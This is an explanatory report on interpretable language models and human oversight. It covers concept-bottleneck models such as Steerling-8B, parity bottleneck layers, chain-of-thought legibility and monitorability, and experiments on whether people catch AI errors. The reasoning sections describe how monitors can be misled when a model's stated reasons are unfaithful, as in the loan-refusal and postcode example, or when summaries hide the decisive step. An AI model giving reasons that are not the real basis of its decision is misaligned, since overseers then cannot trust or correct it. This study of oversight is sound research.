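A made-up example shows how much better the reviewer would have to be at catching the readable model's errors. Suppose an opaque model is right on 90 per cent of 10,000 decisions and a readable one on 88 per cent. Of the decisions she reviews, the reviewer recognises 20 per cent of the opaque model's errors and overturns 1 per cent of either model's right decisions. The last column gives the share of the readable model's errors she must recognise, among those she reviews, for the final results to be equal.

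| Decisions reviewed | Share of reviewed decisions that are wrong | Recognition rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10% opaque, 12% readable | 33% |
| 500, chosen at random | 10% opaque, 12% readable | Not even 100% is enough |
| 500, well selected | 60% for both | 87% |

The loss of two points of accuracy affects every decision, but the reviewer can make up for it only on the decisions she reviews. If she checks all of them, a moderate improvement in how well she recognizes errors is enough. If she checks one in twenty, the cases have to be chosen very well and she has to catch nearly every error among them.

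## Can a large language model be made legible?

A person can read a scorecard because it has a handful of conditions, each with an obvious meaning. A large language model has billions of parameters, and almost none of them means anything on its own. Developers have tried to make such models legible in two ways. Some change the architecture so that part of the computation runs through units a person can name or trace. Others keep the architecture unchanged and rely on the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

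*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test for the first approach. The readable parts must lie on the path from input to output, so that a change to them directly changes the output. A probe fails this test because it only observes the network.

### Steerling's named concepts

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts, which cover subject matter, tone and other properties of text.

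No existing list of concepts was long enough, so the team used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merge them into concepts. A second program then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, passage by passage. Nine people checked 100 of the concepts by looking at each one's most typical words without seeing its name. They recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent.

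When Steerling runs, a transformer, the standard network for language, first turns the text into a list of numbers, h. A concept module then splits h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a fixed list of numbers, which the module multiplies by how active the concept is. The unnamed concepts are patterns the model learned on its own during training, and there are about three times as many of them as named ones. The last layer is linear, so the score of each candidate token is also a sum of these parts. This made-up example shows two candidates for the next word in a reply to a patient.

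| Contribution to the score | "urgent" | "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept "medical emergency" | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Other named concepts | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Remainder | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **4.1** | **3.0** |

If these are the only candidates, "urgent" has a probability of 75 per cent. Setting "medical emergency" to zero lowers the total for "urgent" to 2.0 and its probability to 27 per cent.

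Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown is exact, unlike any post-hoc heat map. But the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up to h even if the concepts were useless. The more important questions are how large the remainder is and whether the concepts match their names.

On the first question, the team reports that concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 88 per cent of the scores. In the example, concepts account for 90 per cent of the score of "urgent", but named concepts account for only 66 per cent. The team also tried removing the remainder, which would raise the figure to 100 per cent, but kept the remainder because the model became too much worse without it.

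A language model compared the names of a sample of concepts with the words each concept promotes, and rated the match at 3.8 out of 5. The named and unnamed concepts can also overlap. A measure of this overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when the model being studied was trained to follow instructions. An overseer who corrects a named concept may therefore leave the same information in an unnamed one.

As in other concept bottlenecks, the network that produces the concepts stays opaque. An overseer could see that "medical emergency" favoured the word "urgent", but not why the concept was active.

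### What Steerling gives up

Pretraining took 320 graphics processors about 21 days, or 161,000 processor-hours. The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with the scores Madsen and colleagues list for ordinary open models of similar size. Those models were all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling.

| Model | Base version, 7 tests | Instruction-following version, 6 tests |
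|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores 6 points below the average of the comparison models, which is roughly the 10 per cent gap that Madsen and colleagues report. The instruction-following version, the one people would use, scores 12 points, or about a quarter, below that average. The comparison models are small and mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap to the best current systems is much larger.

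It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the concepts. Steerling was trained with less computation, and its pretraining data contained little mathematics or code. A mistake in the training schedule also damaged the model's general knowledge, which had to be repaired in an extra phase.

Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller models. They trained ordinary models and versions with a concept module on the same data, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found a small difference in how the two kinds improved as they grew. They conclude that the performance penalty of interpretability does not rise with scale. However, the concept module made up 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4 per cent in Steerling, and the team acknowledges that some of the apparent catching-up reflects this shrinking share. Steerling's prediction error (2.72) was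 also slightly worse than the value projected from the smaller models (2.61). The conclusion is plausible, but confirming it would require an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

### Does correcting a concept correct the answer?

A concept bottleneck is most useful to an overseer if she can fix a wrong answer by fixing a concept. Madsen and colleagues tested the easier question of whether strengthening a concept makes the model write about it. On scales from 0 to 2, the resulting text scored 1.25 for containing the concept and 1.06 for quality, for a combined score of 1.15. An earlier version of the model had scored 1.16 when the team only named the concept in the prompt.

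Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing a model's concepts corrects its mistakes. They gave Steerling 400 short medical cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real patient messages. Three physicians determined which cases described a hazard. Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards.

For each case, the researchers used the other cases to find the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between detected and missed hazards of that kind. They then changed those concepts' values and ran the model again. The table shows the results for the 132 hazards in the physician-written cases.

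| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Hazards detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 |

Every change made the model detect fewer hazards, and changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. It is also odd that switching hazard concepts *off* would correct missed hazards. Basu and colleagues conclude that the changes disturbed the model generally instead of correcting its reasoning.

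A few active concepts could still determine much of Steerling's answer. The researchers suggest that its concepts hardly influence its output because 99.92 per cent of them are practically inactive at any time, but that figure alone doesn't show this. The other 0.08 per cent of its 33,732 named concepts is about 27 concepts, and Steerling's designers limited it to its 32 most active named concepts so that a person could read them. The 20 concepts that the researchers changed may not have been the relevant ones, or the hazard information may have been in the unnamed part.

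The test has other limits. It covers one task, and it appeared in March 2026, five months before Guide Labs described the training meant to make the model respond better to such changes. Basu and colleagues also replaced the concepts' activity values, whereas Guide Labs adds a concept's numbers inside the transformer. A program counted detections by looking for keywords, and refining it raised another model's score from 45 to 73 per cent. Still, this is a direct test of the use that matters most to an overseer, and the result was negative.

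### An opaque model did slightly better

That other model was Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. A probe of its internal activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's written answers detected only 65 of the 144 hazards. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that could only tell physician-written cases from real ones would still detect hazards with an AUROC of about 0.83.

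The researchers also pushed Qwen's activations in the direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. This post-hoc method on an opaque model therefore produced a net gain of 15, while the built-in concepts produced a net loss. But the researchers apparently calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on, and three-quarters of the missed hazards remained. They suggest that a probe might be more useful for flagging cases for human review than for repairing answers.

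### Readable units in every layer

Steerling places its concepts after the transformer. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) instead places a bottleneck inside every layer. A transformer layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token. In this design, the small network receives only a few active features from a very large set.

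Storing all those features in every layer would take too much memory, so the software calculates each one from its number, written in binary. For each position in the feature, it counts the ones in a chosen subset of the binary digits and assigns a plus sign if the count is even or a minus sign if it is odd. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary. A position that uses the first and third digits gets a plus because both are ones, while a position that uses the first two digits gets a minus because only the first is a one. The subsets are chosen so that features interfere with each other very little.

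The parity features have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a trained model's activations into features. In three small language tasks, researchers needed to edit fewer parity features than autoencoder features to change the model's answers, which suggests the model uses the parity features. But automated descriptions of the parity features were less accurate than those of the autoencoder features, and attention still works on the full, unreadable activations.

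The models had 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger one needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as an ordinary model to reach the same prediction error, and each token took 1.2 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long. The same calculation gives 14 times for a small version. Mack and colleagues put the overall range at 8 to 14 times.

Weight-sparse transformers go further, with most of their connections set to zero so that a researcher can follow the few that remain. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) that these models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary ones.

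If an ordinary model took as long to train as Steerling (161,000 processor-hours), these factors imply that an equally capable version with parity layers would take 1.3 to 2.3 million hours, and a weight-sparse one 16 to 161 million. These figures are rough because the factors come from much smaller models and may change with size.

### Four properties of written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model might write that an applicant has a low income and missed two payments before it refuses a loan. This text is in ordinary language, and getting it doesn't require redesigning the network. Whether an overseer can rely on it depends on several properties that people often confuse.

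- **Legibility** is whether the loan officer can follow the text. Clear text can still contain bad reasoning.
- **Coverage** is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. If the lender's rule also requires a certain level of debt and the text doesn't mention debt, a step is missing.
- **Faithfulness** is whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the refusal. If the applicant's postcode tipped the decision, the text is unfaithful, however clear and complete it looks.
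- **Monitorability** is whether a particular monitor, human or software, can use the text to detect the misbehaviour it is looking for. A monitor that checks for discrimination would find nothing wrong with this refusal.

Faithfulness is the hardest to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that measuring it directly would require knowing what the network computed. An overseer can still test a stated reason by changing it in the application and running the model again, but learns little this way about reasons the text never mentioned.

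A model's written reasoning must arguably be at least partly faithful on hard problems, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out steps has to use those steps. Similarly, a person can multiply 7 by 8 in her head and explain it afterwards however she likes, but to multiply two seven-digit numbers she probably needs paper, which then shows how she really got the answer. The argument is weakest for decisions a model can make without writing out steps, and a loan refusal may well be one of them.

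### Grading legibility from 0 to 4

Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measure the first two properties with a scoring guide that any capable language model can apply.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, with small clear pieces | Just a few of the steps |
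| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or the languages are mixed | Some steps, but several important ones are missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the steps |
| 4 | Clear throughout and in the language of the prompt | All of the steps |

The legibility and coverage scores are independent. A complete proof written in Chinese for someone who asked in English gets 0 for legibility but can get 4 for coverage.

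The team checked the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving it reasoning they had deliberately damaged. Garbled text got at most half marks for legibility, and removing steps lowered the coverage score. They then graded five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. The averages below are percentages of the maximum score.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
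| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No model's reasoning scored below 2 for legibility on any question. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave an answer that did not appear in its reasoning.

These scores are reassuring about a narrow set of cases. The team graded only correct answers, because a confused model writes confused text and they wanted to measure transparency separately from ability. The scores therefore don't show how clear a model's reasoning is when its answer is wrong, and wrong answers are what an overseer needs to catch. The models also date from 2025, and the grader was a language model, which may handle dense arguments better than a tired reviewer would. Emmons and colleagues state that the scores do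 not measure faithfulness.

### Can a weaker model continue the reasoning?

If reasoning contains the steps a reader needs, a weaker reader should be able to start from the first half of it and finish the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic tests, and the researchers used only those that all the strong models had solved.

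They cut off each piece of reasoning at many points and gave the first part to a small model, which tried to finish the problem. The small models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. The main measure is

transfer utility = average accuracy of the small models over all cut-off points

Suppose a small model is right 20, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time after reading a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of a text's reasoning. The transfer utility is the average of these figures, 57.5 per cent. If the model reads a second text and is right only 10 per cent of the time at each of the first three points, then 90 per cent at the end, the average is 30 per cent. The second text reveals the answer at the end, but the reasoning before that doesn't help the reader work it out.

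A second measure, evenness, shows whether the help is spread throughout the text or concentrated in one place. Rank 1 in this table is best, and for length it goes to the shortest reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer rank | Evenness rank | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
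| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

A capable model can evidently write reasoning that a weaker one can use. Roytburg and colleagues state in their abstract that the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer, but their table is more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B is the most accurate and ranks eleventh for transfer, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tie for third in accuracy and rank first and third for transfer. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, but the correlation across the twelve overall ranks is only about −0.17.

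Emmons and colleagues' grader also gave GPT-OSS-120B 96.7 per cent for coverage. A strong grader may have judged the model's reasoning complete because the grader could fill the small gaps itself, while a small model got stuck on them. If so, that is a reason to test legibility on the people who will do the checking, such as loan officers or doctors, rather than on either of these models.

The four models with the highest transfer ranks also write some of the longest reasoning. Length does not explain the whole ranking, which stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it, but it does increase reading time. OpenReasoning-32B averages 5,716 tokens per problem, and Gemma-3-12B averages 686. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 18 minutes per problem for the first model and 2 for the second, or about 150 hours and 18 hours for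 500 cases.

Transfer utility also helped predict how well weak models could check solutions in mathematics and logic, but it was less predictive for reasoning that depends on facts. This makes sense because a reader can verify a calculation from the page but has to look up whether two drugs interact.

### The price of training for checkable answers

Developers can also reward a model for writing answers that are easy to check. Roytburg and colleagues trace their approach to a prover-verifier game, a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. A weak model, the verifier, learns to reject wrong solutions from a stronger model, the prover. Developers can then reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.

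This gave an early measurement of how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to produce checkable answers. On school mathematics problems, a model trained this way was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer. As with an interpretable classifier, whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many cases someone checks.

Later work has not settled how much accuracy a model must lose to become legible. Kimi-K2-Thinking's position in the table suggests that accuracy and usable reasoning can go together, although the table doesn't show what that model would have scored with different training. The usual training methods don't seem to encourage usable reasoning, since they reward the final answer. Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models did not track transfer utility either. A developer who wants reasoning that others can use would have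 to measure its usability separately.

### What an outside overseer gets to see

Emmons and colleagues recommend running their grader before each release, so that a developer notices if a change in training makes the reasoning less legible. They could grade only models whose full reasoning they could access. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning.

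A hospital or bank that uses such a model therefore reads a summary of the model's written reasoning, which is itself an account of how the model reached its decision. The summary may be clear even if the reasoning is not, and it may omit the step that would have exposed a mistake. A high legibility score for the hidden reasoning would not measure the quality of the summary, so the hospital or bank would need a separate measurement of the text its staff see.

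### Checking a reason without trusting it

An overseer can use a model's written explanation in two ways. She can treat it as a proof and check each step herself. If every step of a calculation is right, so is the answer, even if the model reached it another way. She can also treat the explanation as evidence of why the model decided as it did, but then it is useful only to the extent that it accurately describes how the model reached its decision.

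For proofs, written reasoning is currently the better choice. The most capable models already produce it, it needs no new architecture, and its main drawback is the time a reader must spend on it. The reader has to be able to verify the steps, which is realistic for a calculation or a quotation from a document but much less so for a claim such as "this shadow is probably harmless".

Neither approach is reliable enough for testimony yet. Steerling gives an exact account of its last step, but part of that account is unnamed, and changing the named part did not correct its mistakes in the one medical test. Parity layers and weight-sparse networks may show more of what a model computes, but few developers would accept the training cost, and someone would still have to interpret the features. A lender that must give the true reason for a refusal would do better to base the decision on a scorecard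 and use the language model only to find the facts the scorecard needs.

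## Do people catch more errors when they can follow the model?

In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked every decision could make up for a readable model's lower accuracy by recognising 33 per cent of its errors instead of 20. Experiments with people can test whether gains of that size are realistic, but many measure other things, such as whether people trust a model or can predict its output.

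### Understanding, trusting, noticing and deciding

A loan officer who works with a scorecard might predict its output, trust it, notice when it is wrong, and make better decisions with it, but each of these can happen without the others. She may correctly predict that the scorecard will reject an applicant and still not notice that the rejection is a mistake, or she may notice the mistake and make a different one when she overrides it.

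Trust in an AI system is a poor guide to how people use its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They distinguish trust, an attitude that researchers often measure with a questionnaire, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Her reliance is appropriate if she can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly.

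The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with wrong advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that this also counts mistakes the person would have made alone. Researchers can separate the two by asking for an answer before they show the advice, and then calculating

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / right first answers that met wrong advice

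relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that met right advice

Suppose a doctor gets wrong advice on 20 scans and agrees with it on 12, which looks like an over-reliance rate of 60 per cent. If she had already misread 7 of those 12 in the same way before seeing the advice, it misled her on only 5. She first read the other 13 scans correctly and kept her answer on 8 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 13, or 62 per cent.

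### A clear model of house prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested an interpretable model, a linear equation for the prices of New York apartments. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people recruited online. The equation used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw the weights or did not. For each ordinary apartment, all versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

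The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The eleventh apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the twelfth had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms in the twelfth apartment raised its predicted price by an implausible $700,000.

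| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | People who saw the weights of the two-feature model did best |
| Stated confidence in the model | Higher for the clear two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale |
| Following its ordinary predictions | No significant difference between those two versions |
| Correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment | People who saw the weights corrected it less |
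| Accuracy on ordinary apartments | Little difference overall, but worst with the clear eight-feature model |

On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have done better by copying its predictions. On the two-bathroom apartment, people without a model did best and those who saw the weights did worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

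People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct its mistakes, even though the weights showed exactly why it was wrong. This is strong evidence against assuming that people who understand a calculation will spot its faults. It is weaker evidence about professional overseers, because each participant saw only one or two bad predictions, all caused by the same flaw, and a property valuer would probably notice a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

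### Why the weights made things worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, in which the numbers distract people from the apartment itself. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one already has in mind. People who saw the weights could work out the model's inflated price, and that figure was on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who could not see the weights often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower figure, which pulled their own estimate in the right direction.

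In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. Later they saw their own first estimate beside the model's prediction, and seeing the model's weights was no longer a disadvantage. This fits both explanations, because these people had already looked at each apartment without distraction and had their own estimate as an anchor. However, this is only a comparison between experiments, and the third also had a shorter practice phase.

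The fourth experiment distinguished between the explanations better. Participants no longer guessed the model's output, and half of the 800 saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message didn't describe the model's reasoning. Without it, people who saw the model's weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole cause. With the message, the difference essentially disappeared.

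### Concept models with real users

A concept bottleneck model might avoid the overload by showing a few words instead of a table of numbers. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people identified two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest".

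Each person judged ten items. The model was right about eight and wrong about two, and participants never learned which. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, with the model's prediction, with its prediction and six concepts, or with concepts they could also change. The table gives the share of items people classified correctly.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
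| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone, on the same items | 80% | 80% |

Adding concepts to the prediction did not significantly raise people's overall accuracy in either study. But there were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction gave the right answer, and accuracy on the model's errors measures how often people caught them. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the prediction. That 13-point gain equals the one the reviewer needed in the earlier example, but it only just reached statistical significance. Bogani and colleagues report no such gain for people who could also change the concepts.

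The bird study did not replicate that result. The AI helped significantly only on images the model classified correctly, where people's accuracy was 74 per cent without AI, 85 per cent with the prediction and about 90 per cent with concepts. On images the model got wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 70 per cent for people working alone, a figure inferred from the published averages. That difference was not significant. The concepts seem to have helped people accept correct predictions more than reject wrong ones.

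The model's error rate in these studies was also much higher than in many systems that need oversight. People who could change the model's concepts overturned 11 per cent of its correct bird predictions and corrected 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If they did the same with a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, their accuracy would be 0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 60 = 88 per cent, seven points worse than the model alone. They might well defer more to a better model, but then they would probably catch fewer of its errors.

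### Who corrects a concept?

Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections always supplied the true value, but Bogani and colleagues' participants changed only 33 per cent of the wrong concepts on birds and 22 per cent on emails. They also changed 5 per cent of the right concepts on birds and 9 per cent on emails. Over a third of those who could change concepts never changed any. The bird study was a favourable test, because the researchers had picked images in which all six concepts were clearly visible and had checked the labels by hand. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, and people given that many would presumably check a smaller share of them.

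When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a bird concept, accuracy in that group rose from 83 to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent with the prediction alone. But this comparison is no longer randomised, and people who use every feature may simply be more careful. The researchers reply that carefulness can't explain the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails. However, being careful may improve accuracy more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

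They also attribute the rise mainly to people resisting the model's errors. On images the model got wrong, accuracy was 65 per cent among active users and 60 per cent in the whole group, while on images it got right, accuracy was 91 and 89 per cent. The model was right about four images in five, so by these rounded figures, catching errors accounts for about 1 point of the rise and accepting correct predictions for 1.6 points.

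### Doctors and a second opinion on skin

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions and could change the model's concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale". The model correctly diagnosed 70 per cent of the photographs, and the participants 78 per cent.

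Seven of the 12 doctors made a total of 93 changes to the model's concepts. These changes tended to make the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve to match, which suggests that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. The doctors who made changes diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for the others. Every doctor had both the model and its concepts, so the study can't show whether either helped. A group of 12 is also too small to reveal anything but a very large effect.

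When a doctor changed a concept on a photograph, the final diagnosis matched the model's original one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when the doctor changed none. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that making changes brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's real accuracy. The doctors may equally have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

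The same team had 104 other people, mostly students and university staff, play blackjack with a concept model that suggested moves. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 85 to 91 per cent with an accurate model and from 78 to 81 per cent with a less accurate one. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain. Each group had 13 people, and the effect of seeing the concepts was significant only on a one-sided test.

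Little of this research involves professionals. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Casolin and colleagues cite one comparison in a clinical setting, by Du and colleagues, in which the style of explanation did not significantly change how often people accepted the recommendations. The MASAI breast-screening trial involved working radiologists but did not test explanations of the AI's scores.

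### Explanations added to an opaque model

Most experiments test post-hoc explanations, and their results on over-reliance are often worse. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people AI advice with no explanation, with the most important features, with similar examples, or with both. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance. Those with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand.

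This is the clearest sign that people can mistake a readable model for a correct one. It also raises a concern about prototype models, but only indirectly, because these examples were post-hoc. Results on examples conflict. Casolin and colleagues cite an image experiment by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice.

People can also look for faults in the prototypes before anyone uses the model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants looked at the picture patches behind each prototype in a model called PIP-Net and marked those that did not focus on the right object. This is an auditor's task, whereas a reviewer with one new picture has to decide whether its resemblance to the prototypes justifies the label.

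### Warnings on a language model's advice

If explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance, a change to the way the advice appears might. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such changes with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. None of the changes showed how the model worked:

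- a disclaimer that encouraged people to check the answer;
- highlighting on the words the model was least certain about;
- guidance that did not state the answer outright.

The changes reduced over-reliance, but generally by making people rely less on all advice, right or wrong. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect, perhaps because a model's uncertainty about a word doesn't always mean uncertainty about the claim. Withholding the answer helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

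A general drop in reliance reduces errors only if the advice is wrong often enough. Suppose a warning on yes-or-no decisions makes people reject an extra 10 per cent of wrong advice and an extra 5 per cent of right advice. The warning reduces total errors only if more than a third of the advice is wrong. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, the warning prevents 1 error per 100 cases and causes 4.5.

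### The average over hundreds of experiments

Results vary so much between experiments that an average is useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI. Both papers give results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

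| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results included | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gain over people alone |

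If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The negative figures mean that, on average, an organisation would have got better results by leaving the task to either the person or the AI, whichever was better alone.

The favorable result for explanations in the last row may have little to do with catching errors. An explanation that persuades people to follow a strong model more often will raise their accuracy above what they achieve alone, even if they never catch a mistake. The finding is also exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

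In the 2024 analysis, whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. In the task on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the combination 69. In the task on birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the combination 90. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an employer may gain more by choosing a skilled reviewer than by adding an explanation.

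### Do explanations help only when they make checking cheap?

Casolin and colleagues describe an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues that could explain many of the disappointing results. It treats over-reliance as a choice, in which people skip the check when it costs them more than it is worth. One can write this as

check if chance of wrong advice × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

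Suppose an error is as bad as losing 60 minutes of work, 10 per cent of the advice is wrong, and a check reveals half of the errors. Checking is worth up to 3 minutes per case, so a reviewer would sensibly ignore an explanation that takes 5 minutes to read and use one that takes 2. If only 2 per cent of the advice is wrong, checking is worth up to 36 seconds. The reviewer may also weigh time against errors differently from other people, because she spends the time but the patient or applicant suffers the error.

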